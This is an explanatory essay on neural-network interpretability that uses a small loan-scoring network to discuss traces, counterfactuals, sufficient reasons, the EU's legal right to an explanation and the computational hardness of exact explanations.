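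In *What is Interpretability?*, the philosophers Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher follow a view from the philosophy of science that the description of a mechanism should stop at whatever level a discipline takes to be unproblematic. For a network that classifies medical images, they would stop at nodes and layers and take the hardware for granted, unless something about the classification turned out to depend on it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the right level depends on the purpose. They quote a saying that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. An account at the highest precision would contain a lot of noise, but someone who has to guarantee a critical system's behavior may need more precision than someone who only wants to monitor it.

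A coarser graph is shorter but not necessarily clearer to the applicant. The three-node version reduces the calculation to two lists and a score, and the list (1, 1) doesn't help someone who doesn't know what its entries stand for. In the five-node version, h1 and h2 happen to have readable meanings. A large network may have no node for "debts too high" at any level of detail, so researchers look for groups of nodes, called circuits, that carry out a task they can name.

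### A graph that runs once for every token

The loan network runs once per applicant. A chatbot's answer takes many runs, because each run of the language model behind it predicts only the next token, a short piece of text. The model's input is the text so far, with each token represented by a list of numbers. In a transformer, these lists pass through a stack of layers, each with two main steps. The attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. Then a small network processes each token's list separately. Like the loan network, it is built from weighted sums and a nonlinear function, but it has thousands of nodes. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

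The graph of one run contains no loops. After each run, separate software picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random, weighted by probability, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, so a letter of 300 tokens takes 300 runs. The person at the chat window may well think the answer comes from a single calculation, since the window does not show the separate runs or the probabilities of the tokens that were not picked.

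Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish the language model from the language model system, which also includes the software that picks the tokens and often further parts, such as hidden instructions, other models, or tools for looking things up. Users deal with the system, while researchers who study the inside of networks mostly explain the model. Suppose the bank's chatbot tells the applicant that their debts were too high. A trace of one run of the model could show that the word "debts" had a probability of 40% at that point. It could not show how the software then picked that word, or whether the chatbot had access to the loan network's calculation.

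One could close part of this gap by drawing all 300 runs as one long graph, with the lottery's random numbers as extra inputs. *What is Interpretability?* mentions the same technique, called unrolling, for recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves. The unrolled trace would be complete again, but enormous. If Mistral Large 4 uses each of its 49 billion active parameters about once per token, writing the letter takes roughly 15 trillion multiplications.

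### Whether a trace explains the output

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the trace the "straightforward explanation" of an output. Every network has one for every input. It amounts to a formal proof that the network f turns the input x into the output y, since each line follows from the lines before it. If the second line of the trace gave the debts as 5, the applicant would know that the bank had the wrong figure. An auditor could use the trace to check that the score came from the network the bank says it uses.

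Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless think that a trace is rarely a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They see understanding something as closely related to being able to compress it. The positions of an idealised pendulum over an hour would fill a long table, but someone who knows the equation and the starting position doesn't need the table and can predict the next hour as well. A trace is much longer than the output it accounts for and covers only one case. An applicant with debts of 3.1 needs seven new lines, and the two traces don't show what they have in common. A description can also be short without being a good explanation. Their example is a compressed computer file, which is smaller than the original and usually no easier to understand.

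Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher defend the opposite emphasis. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. It agreed with expert assessments in 90% of cases when a hospital tried it. To explain why the network put an image in a category, they would list the weights, the connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The result follows deductively from these. This satisfies Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 account of explanation, in which one explains an event by deducing it from true premises that include at least one law or something like a law. Here, the way the weights turn inputs into outputs serves as the law.

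Adding premises to a valid deduction does not make it less valid. For example, we can explain why a steel ball rolls across a table by saying that someone has put a magnet near it and magnets attract steel. A physicist could give a longer explanation using the exact forces, the friction of the table and the laws of motion. Most people would find it harder to follow, but it would still explain why the ball moved. Likewise, adding a layer to the network cannot make an explainable output inexplicable.

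Erasmus and colleagues separate explanation from understanding and argue that complexity can destroy understanding. In their account, a person who understands something must have an explanation of it and also meet a further condition that depends on the person, such as grasping the explanation. People learning a subject, for example, often have a correct explanation before they understand it. This separation has an advantage over definitions of explanation that include the audience, such as the one by Merry and colleagues. Under those definitions, the same printout can be an explanation for the engineer and stop being one when she hands it to the applicant.

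Erasmus and colleagues use the word "interpretation" only for moving from one explanation to another that is easier to understand, which is what the applicant needs.

An explanation can cover only some of a network's inputs. For example, a network that has learned to remove minus signs turns both −3 and 3 into 3, but for positive numbers it returns its input. Similarly, for applicants whose debts are above $20,000 but below their income, both ReLU operations in the loan network pass their totals on unchanged, so the score is x1 − 3·x2 + 3. For the refused applicant, the score is 4 − 9 + 3 = −2.

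One can also replace a symbol with its meaning, such as "debt above $20,000" for h2, if that meaning is known, or look for a shorter deduction from the same premises to the same conclusion. Erasmus and colleagues mention the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with at most four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. The deduction in that proof is too long for anyone to hold in mind, and so is a trace of a large network.

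On this view, every network counts as explainable, so calling a network explainable no longer helps a bank or a regulator choose between two of them. Erasmus and colleagues accept that many bad explanations still count as explanations. For instance, an irrelevant addition makes an explanation worse, but someone who says that salt dissolved because it was hexed salt and all salt dissolves has still explained why it dissolved. They do not think that the complexity of accurate networks is irrelevant in this way, but some of it is. The trace of single operations for the loan network includes the line 0 × 4 = 0, which contributes nothing to the score. The zero makes that line easy to spot. In a large network, thousands of small contributions may nearly cancel, and the trace lists them in the same way as the few that determined the result.

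Both groups agree that the trace is correct and that a person needs something else made from it, but they set different conditions for what is made. Erasmus and colleagues allow an interpretation to be an approximation, a simpler function whose outputs are close to the network's. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, similar outputs are not enough, and an explanation is faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, the linear score x1 − 2·x2 matches the loan network's −2 for the refused applicant, but it contains nothing that corresponds to h1 or h2, and once the applicant has paid off $10,000 it gives 0 where the network gives 1.

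## What end users ask for, and what the law requires

Erasmus and colleagues, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, start from what a network computes and consider what makes a good account of it. One can also start from the questions people have about a result. For *Questioning the AI* (2020), Vera Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller interviewed 20 IBM designers who worked on 16 AI products, and compiled a bank of questions that users ask. Some are about the whole system, such as what data it learned from and how often it is wrong. Others are about a single result, such as why the user got it and not a different one, what would happen if the input changed, and what the user would have to change to get the result they want. The designers were speaking for their users, so the bank is a useful checklist but doesn't show how common each question is among, say, loan applicants.

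### Why this and not that

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to each other. One of his main findings is that "why" questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. People often leave this alternative, called the foil, unstated, but the right answer depends on it.

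Suppose the refused applicant knows two people who got loans from the same bank.

| | Income | Debt | h1 | h2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Neighbour | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Colleague | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

If the applicant is comparing themselves with the neighbour, the refusal is explained by the debts, which lowered the score by one point through h1 and two through h2. If the comparison is with the colleague, it is explained by the income, and h2 makes no difference because it is 1 for both the applicant and the colleague. Both explanations are true of the same refusal. The bank can find them by using the formula to produce a trace for each person and comparing the traces. But it also has to know which comparison the applicant has in mind, and that information isn't in θ or any trace.

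People also expect an explanation to be selective. According to Miller, they pick one or two causes out of many, and tend to choose something unusual or something a person could have done differently. A trace lists everything, including the last bias of −1, which contributed to the refusal just as the debts did, since with a bias of +1 the applicant would have scored 0 and got the loan. Few people would accept the bias as the reason, because it is the same for everyone. To say whether debts of $30,000 are unusual, the bank would have to compare them with other applicants' debts, which are in its records but not in the formula or this applicant's trace.

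Finally, Miller describes explanation as social, part of a conversation in which a good explainer considers what the listener already knows. An applicant who has just filled in the form knows how large their debts are, but may not know that the bank subtracts them from income. If the applicant asks why the bank does this, someone at the bank has to answer from experience with borrowers, because training left no record of reasons.

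### What would change the result

The formula is most useful for "what if" questions. An applicant who wonders whether paying off $5,000 would be enough can ask the bank to run the network again with debts of 2.5. The score is then −0.5, so the payment would not be enough.

"What would I have to change?" is a harder question because the bank has to search for a suitable input instead of testing one. For someone with an income of 4 and debts between 2 and 4, the loan network's score is 7 − 3·x2, which reaches zero when x2 is 2⅓. Paying off about $6,700 would be enough, and so would earning $20,000 more with the same debts. Each of these changed inputs is a counterfactual. A large network has no short formula to solve, so finding its counterfactuals requires special search methods.

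The question bank also includes the reverse question of how much could change without affecting the result. For example, the neighbour could borrow another $3,300 elsewhere and still qualify for the loan.

Such answers hold only for the current network. Paying off the debts may take two years, and by then the bank may have retrained the network and changed θ. The formula also doesn't exclude changes that nobody can make. If age were also an input, "be ten years younger" could be a correct answer, and someone at the bank would have to withhold it.

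### Can I rely on it

A reader can't tell from the formula or the trace whether a score is right. If the developer trained the loan network with a sigmoid in the last layer, the sigmoid would turn the applicant's −2 into 0.12, which looks like a 12% chance of repaying. To find out whether about 12% of applicants with this score repay, the bank would have to check how many earlier borrowers with similar scores repaid their loans. This is difficult for low scores, because the bank refuses those applicants and never learns whether they would have repaid.

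People deciding whether to trust an answer seem to want a number showing how likely it is to be right. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* that end users of generative AI, which produces text or images, felt the lack of statements of confidence more than almost anything else. Miller argues that probabilities matter little in explanations and that people find a cause more satisfying than a statistic, but someone deciding whether to trust an answer is not asking for its cause.

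### What users of generative AI say they lack

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 end users, 94 people who build AI systems or products, and 56 who work on AI policy. Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, including source citations, plain-language explanations, independent audits and a way to complain, and said whether a generative AI tool they used offered each one. Only 28% of end users said that current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

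To compare what people want with what they think they get, the researchers converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available. The mean gap was 35 points for end users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders, although a chart note gives 35.6, 23.0 and 19.4. All three groups rated the features about equally important, with averages between 82 and 84, so the gaps differ almost entirely because of differences in reported availability. For statements of confidence, the gap was 55 points among end users and about 30 in the other two groups. Because the calculation subtracts a percentage of yes-or-no answers from a rating, a gap of 35 has no clear meaning by itself, and the comparison between groups is more informative.

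Availability here means that respondents believed their tool had a feature. 80% of builders but only 66% of end users said their tool provided privacy information. Some builders may simply have known where to look. The calculation also leaves out everyone who didn't know whether a feature existed, which for independent audits was 121 of the 400 respondents.

The sample also does not represent the public. The researchers recruited 290 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 110 through their own professional networks. Everyone had to speak English, about two thirds lived in the United States or South Africa, and only six people were 65 or older. The end users all used generative AI in their main role, so the sample leaves out people who avoid it and people who only receive decisions that others make with it.

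The survey also tested whether priorities depend on the situation. Everyone first considered a chatbot's answer about the location of the magnetic north pole, and end users then considered one about the causes of a headache. For the magnetic pole, 12% of end users ranked a statement of what the system should not be used for among the three most useful additions. For the headache, 44% did, while 74% chose a source and 66% chose an explanation, which was a statement that the chatbot had reviewed medical articles and health websites. The scenario did not show whether this was true, and a false statement would fail the accuracy condition in Merry and colleagues' definition of an explanation. The survey therefore shows which statements people want to see, but a company could add all of them to its chatbot even if none were accurate.

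Only 8% chose a way to report a wrong answer or request a review. This is probably weak evidence about what refused borrowers want, because they have a decision to overturn and none of the scenarios involved such a decision. A person with a headache, for example, can ignore the chatbot and see a doctor.

In a focus group, end users also wanted to know where their data went and who was accountable for it. One participant asked about the companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?" Nobody could answer that by explaining how the network works. Smith and colleagues conclude that research on explanation has concentrated too much on individual outputs. This is a useful correction to Miller's account of how to explain an event well, because people may also want to know about the organisation behind the event.

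### Tools for developers, and two kinds of expert

Smith and colleagues think end users are worse off partly because people with technical training design the tools and documents. Model cards, which describe a model's training data and limits, were familiar to 76% of builders but only 32% of end users.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, similarly conclude from the studies they review that methods for explaining a network after training have mostly helped developers find faults in their models. These methods came out of a field whose intended audience was end users, and which a 2016 programme by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, helped establish. Afroogh and colleagues also cite Hoffman's analysis of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021, most of which gave shallow explanations. Features that let the user and the system adapt to each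 other contributed most to understanding but were the least used, which fits Miller's view of explanation as a conversation.

However, tools that suit developers better than end users may still not suit developers well. Afroogh and colleagues write that existing methods serve none of the groups well. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists trusted popular explanation tools too much and misused them.

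The word "expert" can also mean either someone with technical knowledge or someone with domain knowledge. Suppose a network classifies a tissue sample as cancerous, and the software overlays a heat map that shows in red the areas of the image that most affected the result. The developer knows how the software calculates the colours but can't tell whether the red area contains anything of medical interest. The pathologist sees that it contains misshapen cell nuclei, and may conclude that the network responded to them. But the map shows only which area affected the result, and the network could have responded to the stain or to a blur in the same area. The pathologist would need to know how such maps work to see that her conclusion doesn't follow.

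Afroogh and colleagues distinguish three ways a network can be opaque. Developers may be unable to follow the calculation, domain experts may be unable to connect it to what they know of their field, and lay people may be unable to make everyday sense of it. The loan officer is much like the pathologist, since knowing borrowers does not help with reading a network. The applicant has no training in lending or neural networks but knows more about their own finances than anyone else involved, which helps them spot mistakes.

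Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts test and certify complex networks, instead of explaining them to users after the fact. They point out that people have used the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) safely for decades, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Certification is a good answer for the loan officer who wants to know whether to rely on the scores. It helps a refused applicant less, because a network that is right about 95% of applicants is still wrong about the other 5%, and the certificate doesn't show which ones. To contest a decision, an applicant needs information about their own case.

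### The right to an explanation

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns an Austrian customer, identified only as CK, who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet assessed her credit. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Administrative Court in Vienna, the score it sent her indicated very good credit, though the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Another Austrian court had already ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK sued.

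The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose to her. The expert listed four items: her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. For the loan applicant, the first three items would amount to x, f(x; θ) and much of the trace.

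The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what this means. The judges reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest such decisions, which the GDPR also allows. Because people can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons, the judges recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

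They rejected both of the engineer's descriptions because neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's factors and intervals suggest a table of points rather than a neural network. Even the formula behind such a table may be too complex to serve as an explanation, and a list of a network's weights is no more likely to serve as one. A company may still provide the formula along with an explanation, which could help someone who wants the calculation checked.

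The judges added that a company must explain its calculation even if it is complicated. The explanation must describe what was "actually applied", so a plausible story that doesn't match the calculation is not enough. It must also be concise, so the company can't simply hand over the full calculation. For a large network, it may not yet be possible to write an explanation that meets both conditions, and the judges did not resolve this difficulty. A bank that can't explain its network could switch to a simpler model, though the judgment does not require it to.

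The Court gave one example of what might be enough. For profiling like CK's, a national court could accept information on how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. The loan applicant would then learn about the $6,700 of debt or the $20,000 of income. This helps someone who wants to apply again, but it is weaker protection against unfair treatment, because many different changes may reverse a refusal. If a different postcode would also have led to approval, the bank could truthfully report only the debts and leave out what the applicant most needs for a complaint.

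This right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can't necessarily avoid it by having an employee take the last step. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet objected that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves where access would compromise such a secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit this general exclusion. According to the CJEU press release, a company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

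The conflict is smaller than it appears because the Court considers the formula, which a company most wants to protect, insufficient as an explanation on its own. Without disclosing any weights, a bank can tell an applicant that paying off $6,700 would have been enough for approval. A large number of answers could still reveal the network's parameters. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* shows that someone who can choose the inputs and see the exact outputs can recover the parameters of small ReLU networks almost perfectly. An applicant asking about one refusal gets far too little information to do this.

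### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that bases a decision about them on certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

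Unlike the GDPR provision, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated. It can therefore help an applicant whose loan officer considered the score alongside other documents before refusing the loan. The bank must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention how the system arrived at its output, so it is uncertain how much a bank would have to reveal about the score itself. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that the information must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, which is also how the Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

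It is also uncertain whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), shows that the amendment kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) specifies that the postponed rules are in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, and start on 2 December 2027 for these systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and a bank could argue that until they apply, no credit-scoring system falls under Article 86. The GDPR right that CK relied on does not depend on these dates.

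## Exact explanations as rules, and what they cost to compute

The Court of Justice suggested that a company might explain a decision by describing how different data would have led to a different result. For the loan network, a bank could do this exactly, because two short rules give the network's decision for every possible applicant.

### From ReLU nodes to two rules

A ReLU node is on if its total is positive and off otherwise. In the loan network, h1 is on if income is greater than debt, and h2 is on if debt is above $20,000. As long as neither node switches, the score follows a single linear formula. A set of inputs on which the same nodes are on is called a linear region. Two nodes allow four combinations, and each of them occurs for some applicants. With income and debt in units of $10,000, the regions are:

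| Income and debt | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income above debt, debt at most 2 | on | off | income − debt − 1 | approve if income ≥ debt + 1 |
| income above debt, debt above 2 | on | on | income − 3 × debt + 3 | approve if income ≥ 3 × debt − 3 |
| income not above debt, debt at most 2 | off | off | −1 | refuse |
| income not above debt, debt above 2 | off | on | 3 − 2 × debt | refuse |

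Nobody in the last two regions has enough income to meet the condition for their level of debt, so the table reduces to two rules:

- If the debt is at most $20,000, approve the loan if the income is at least the debt plus $10,000.
- If the debt is above $20,000, approve the loan if the income is at least three times the debt, minus $30,000.

The refused applicant owes $30,000, so the second rule applies. It requires an income of $60,000, and the applicant earns $40,000.

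The rules are tidy because the parameters are round numbers. After the training step worked out earlier, the second rule would require an income of about 2.58 times the debt, minus $26,900. The new rules would be just as exact, apart from rounding, but a loan officer would need a calculator to tell which one applied.

### Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons

The second rule confirms the applicant's two counterfactuals, paying off about $6,700 of debt or earning $20,000 more. Doing some of each also works, as long as income is at least 3 × debt − 3.

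Which of these changes is smallest depends on how we measure them. If we add up the dollars, the smallest change is to pay off about $6,700. If we plot income against debt and take the nearest approved point, it is to pay off $6,000 and earn $2,000 more. If we count the answers changed on the form, reducing only the debt and raising only the income are equally small. The network doesn't determine which measure is right, so whoever writes the explanation has to choose one.

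A sufficient reason is a subset of the input's features that guarantees the output, whatever the other features are. Barceló and colleagues illustrate this with a journal that rejects every paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content. In the loan network, an income of $5,000 is a sufficient reason for refusal, since even people without debts need an income of $10,000.

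For the refused applicant, the only sufficient reason is the income and the debt together, which is everything on the form. A debt of $30,000 alone doesn't guarantee refusal, because someone with that debt and an income of $60,000 would get the loan. An income of $40,000 alone doesn't guarantee it either, because the neighbour with the same income and debts of $20,000 was approved.

But if the bank offers this loan only to people who earn less than $60,000, the debt of $30,000 is a sufficient reason by itself, even though the network and the applicant are the same. Whether a reason is sufficient depends on the other possible applicants, so a bank that gives one should state which applicants it assumed were possible.

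### A tree that imitates the network

The two rules can be drawn as a decision tree that first tests whether the debt is above $20,000 and then compares the income with the debt. Most decision trees test only one fact at a time, such as whether the income is at least $30,000. Such a tree can only approximate a rule like "income at least three times the debt, minus $30,000" with a staircase-shaped boundary, and a closer fit takes more tests.

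A very simple imitation of the network would refuse everyone with debts above $20,000 and approve everyone else who earns at least $30,000. It matches the network's decisions for the applicant and the neighbour. But it refuses the colleague who earns $70,000 and owes $30,000, whom the network approves. It would also lead the applicant to pay off $10,000, when $6,700 would be enough.

Rule extraction means turning a trained network into rules that people can read. One approach runs many real or invented cases through the network and fits a decision tree to the results. This works without access to the network's parameters, but the tree can make mistakes. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), who study networks that control autonomous systems, object in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* that a simplified copy of this kind can't be used to guarantee that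 the original network is safe.

### How many rules a larger network needs

The other approach is to extract the rules from the network itself, one region at a time. Suppose the bank asks for four facts about each applicant and uses a 4-16-16-1 network, which has 369 parameters. Its 32 ReLU nodes allow 2^32 on-off patterns, or about 4.3 billion.

Most of these patterns can't occur. Each node in the first layer divides the possible applicants into those who switch it on and those who don't, and the border between them is flat, like a line on a sheet of paper or a plane in a room. Two lines can divide a sheet into at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 pieces, which matches the loan network. In four dimensions, the maximum for 16 such borders is

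1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517,

where the terms count the ways of choosing none, one, two, three or four of the 16. Within each of these pieces, the second layer's totals are again linear in the four facts, so its 16 nodes can divide the piece into at most 2,517 smaller ones. The whole network therefore has at most 2,517², or about 6.3 million, linear regions.

This is far fewer than 4.3 billion, but nobody could read 6.3 million rules. The limit also rises quickly with the number of inputs. If the form had 20 numerical questions, a single layer of 100 nodes could create up to 7 × 10^20 regions.

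Real networks may have far fewer regions than these limits allow. Woods and colleagues cite several studies that observed this, including Boris Hanin and David Rolnick's 2019 paper *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. They also mention a program that can list all the regions of some networks with thousands of nodes. But they consider listing them all generally infeasible, because even very small networks have a great many regions and finding them takes a lot of computation.

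### Explaining one region at a time

The applicant doesn't need a complete list, because their data fall into only one region. Woods and colleagues use this to answer "why" questions. Their program runs the network, records which nodes are on, and writes each node's state as an inequality. It then adds the condition for the network's decision and removes every inequality that follows from the others. It finds these by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, for each inequality.

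The method gives three conditions for the loan network's approval of the colleague: the income is above the debt, the debt is above $20,000, and the income is at least 3 × debt − $30,000. The first follows from the other two, so the program deletes it. For the refused applicant, the program can't delete any of the conditions, so the explanation keeps all three: the debt is above $20,000, the income is above the debt, and the income is less than 3 × debt − $30,000.

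The middle condition is odd, because earning more than one owes is no reason for a refusal. It appears because it marks the edge of the region, but the bank also refuses people on the other side of that edge. Woods and colleagues call their explanations minimally complete, but here that is true only within one region. The rule derived from all four regions is shorter and covers more people.

To answer a "why not" question, the program first checks whether the other decision occurs anywhere in the same region. If it doesn't, the program tries the regions that differ by one node, then by two, and so on. It reports the conditions that separate the applicant's region from the first region it finds where the other decision occurs.

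Someone with an income of $20,000 and debts of $30,000 is in a region where nobody gets a loan. Some people do get one once h1 is on, so the explanation for the denial is "because your income is not above your debt." This would be misleading as advice, because with an income of $35,000 the person would meet the condition and still be $25,000 short of qualifying.

In the worst case, a "why not" search checks every on-off pattern, though Woods and colleagues expect it to stop early in practice. The length of the explanations is a more immediate problem. For the 4-16-16-1 network, an explanation could contain over 30 inequalities, each involving all four facts. Woods and colleagues concede that such explanations are "arguably not very satisfying" and that they still need feedback from real users. They suggest listing a region's corner points instead, which show the range of each input, but a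 box in 20 dimensions has over a million corners.

### Three questions for three kinds of model

Barceló and colleagues asked in general how hard it is to compute explanations for different kinds of model. They considered forms with only yes-or-no answers and a model that approves or refuses, and studied three questions:

- What is the smallest number of answers that would have to change to reverse the decision?
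- What is the smallest sufficient reason for the decision?
- If some answers are fixed, how many of the possible ways to fill in the rest lead to approval?

The third question gives the probability of approval if all the remaining answers are equally likely and independent of each other.

Suppose a bank decides whom to approve with a perceptron, a network without a middle layer. The perceptron gives 3 points for a steady job, 2 points for owning a home and −4 points for an earlier default, then subtracts 2 from the total. The bank approves anyone with a score of at least 0. Someone with a steady job, no home and an earlier default scores 3 − 4 − 2 = −3, so the bank rejects them.

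Without the default, the score would be 1, so changing one answer is enough to change the decision. The default is also a sufficient reason, since even a homeowner with a job would score only −1 with it. Both explanations are easy to find because each fact adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. A program can sort the facts by how much they matter for the decision and take them in order, starting with the most important.

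By contrast, with every known general method for counting exactly how many forms lead to approval, the work grows very quickly with the number of questions for some sets of points. Here we can try all eight possible forms and find that three lead to approval, but with 30 questions there would be about a billion forms.

Barceló and colleagues compared perceptrons with ReLU networks and with decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. The table shows their results and includes a fourth question, whether a given set of answers is a sufficient reason.

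| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ2p-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Counting approvals | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" here means in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. For the other problems, no known method is always fast, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

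NP-complete problems have solutions that are easy to check but may be hard to find. If someone proposes a change to the form, one run of the network shows whether it reverses the decision, but finding a change that does may require trying a huge number of combinations. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them.

In coNP-complete problems, counterexamples are easy to check. A single form that contains the supposed sufficient reason but leads to the opposite decision shows that the reason is not sufficient. Confirming the reason requires ruling out every such form.

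Σ2p-complete problems combine both difficulties. Many sets of answers could be the smallest sufficient reason, and checking even one is coNP-complete. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which can be much harder than finding one.

### A logic puzzle made of ReLU nodes

ReLU networks are hard to explain in this sense because they can encode logic puzzles. If x and y are each 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) is 1 exactly when x is 0, so it computes "not x". ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 exactly when both are 1, so it computes "x and y". Combining these two operations can produce "or" and any other statement in yes-or-no logic.

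Suppose a museum wants to post guards at the junctions of its corridors, so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. Finding out whether a given number of guards is enough is an NP-complete problem known as vertex cover. Take three junctions A, B and C, with a corridor between each pair, and set A to 1 if a guard stands there and to 0 otherwise. For the corridor between A and B, the node

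ReLU(1 − A − B)

is 1 if nobody guards the corridor and 0 if somebody does. With one such node per corridor, let the score be minus their sum, so that it reaches 0 only when every corridor has a guard.

The empty museum scores −3. With one guard at A, one corridor is still unguarded and the score is −1. Adding a second guard at B raises the score to 0. So the smallest change that turns a "no" into a "yes" is to add two guards, which is also the answer to the puzzle.

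Such a network can be built for any museum, so a program that could quickly find the smallest counterfactual for every ReLU network could also quickly solve every vertex cover problem, and therefore every other NP-complete problem. Barceló and colleagues also use vertex cover to prove their result, but they build the network from general logic gates. There are about 10^29 ways to place 50 guards in a museum with 100 junctions.

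### How much the hardness results prove

These results concern only worst cases, which Barceló and colleagues name as a limitation. The museum network exists only to encode a puzzle, and a bank's network may be much easier to explain. If NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe, then no method is fast for every network, but a method could still be fast for most networks that people actually train. Explanations are also easier to compute when there are few possible inputs. For a form with 20 yes-or-no questions, a computer can try all of the roughly one million possible sets of answers.

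Their table also doesn't rank the models in a simple order. Counting is #P-complete for both perceptrons and networks, even though many people regard perceptrons as easy to interpret. But Barceló and colleagues found that for perceptrons, exact counting is fast if the weights are small whole numbers, and there is always a fast way to get a good approximation. Under standard assumptions, neither is true for networks. Decision diagrams and perceptrons can't be ranked against each other, because each is easier for one of the questions.

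The evidence on depth is weaker. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. But the proof relies on an unproven assumption about a finer scale of computational difficulty, and it covers only networks whose weights have a limited number of digits.

Most importantly for an end user, an explanation that is fast to compute can still be useless. A program can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a large perceptron's output, but that reason may be as hard to follow as a regression with thousands of terms. "Your debt is above $20,000" is easy to understand, even if a computer needs a week to prove that it is a sufficient reason. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and they point out that most definitions refer to people.

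### One applicant or all of them

An auditor may want to know which questions on the form matter at all. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a global sufficient reason as a set of questions whose answers determine the decision for every applicant. Finding the smallest such set is harder than finding the smallest reason for a single applicant's decision in perceptrons, but easier in ReLU networks, where the global problem is coNP-complete and the single-applicant problem is Σ2p-complete. For decision diagrams, the smallest global reason can be found quickly.

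Bassan and colleagues trace this to the number of candidate reasons. There is only one global sufficient reason from which no question can be removed, but a single decision can have an enormous number of smallest reasons. Suppose a bank approves everyone who answers yes to at least 10 of 20 questions. If an applicant answers yes to all 20, any 10 of those answers are a sufficient reason, which gives 184,756 equally short explanations. All of them are correct, so the bank could choose whichever it preferred.

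The global reason contains exactly those questions where changing one answer alone can change somebody's decision. This is useful to someone who suspects that the bank discriminates by postcode. Two applicants who differ only in their postcode and get different decisions would prove that it matters, but it is harder to prove that no such pair exists.

However, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the global reason often includes nearly every question, so they also study a looser version. In this version, one customer is picked at random from the bank's records, and then a second who gave the same answers to the chosen questions. Those questions are good enough if the network treats both customers alike with a probability of, say, 95%.

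A program can start with all the questions and remove them one at a time, as long as the probability stays above 95%. Bassan and colleagues prove that, on a fixed set of records, this takes polynomial time even for neural networks and ends with a set from which nothing more can be removed. The method works because adding a question never lowers the overall probability.

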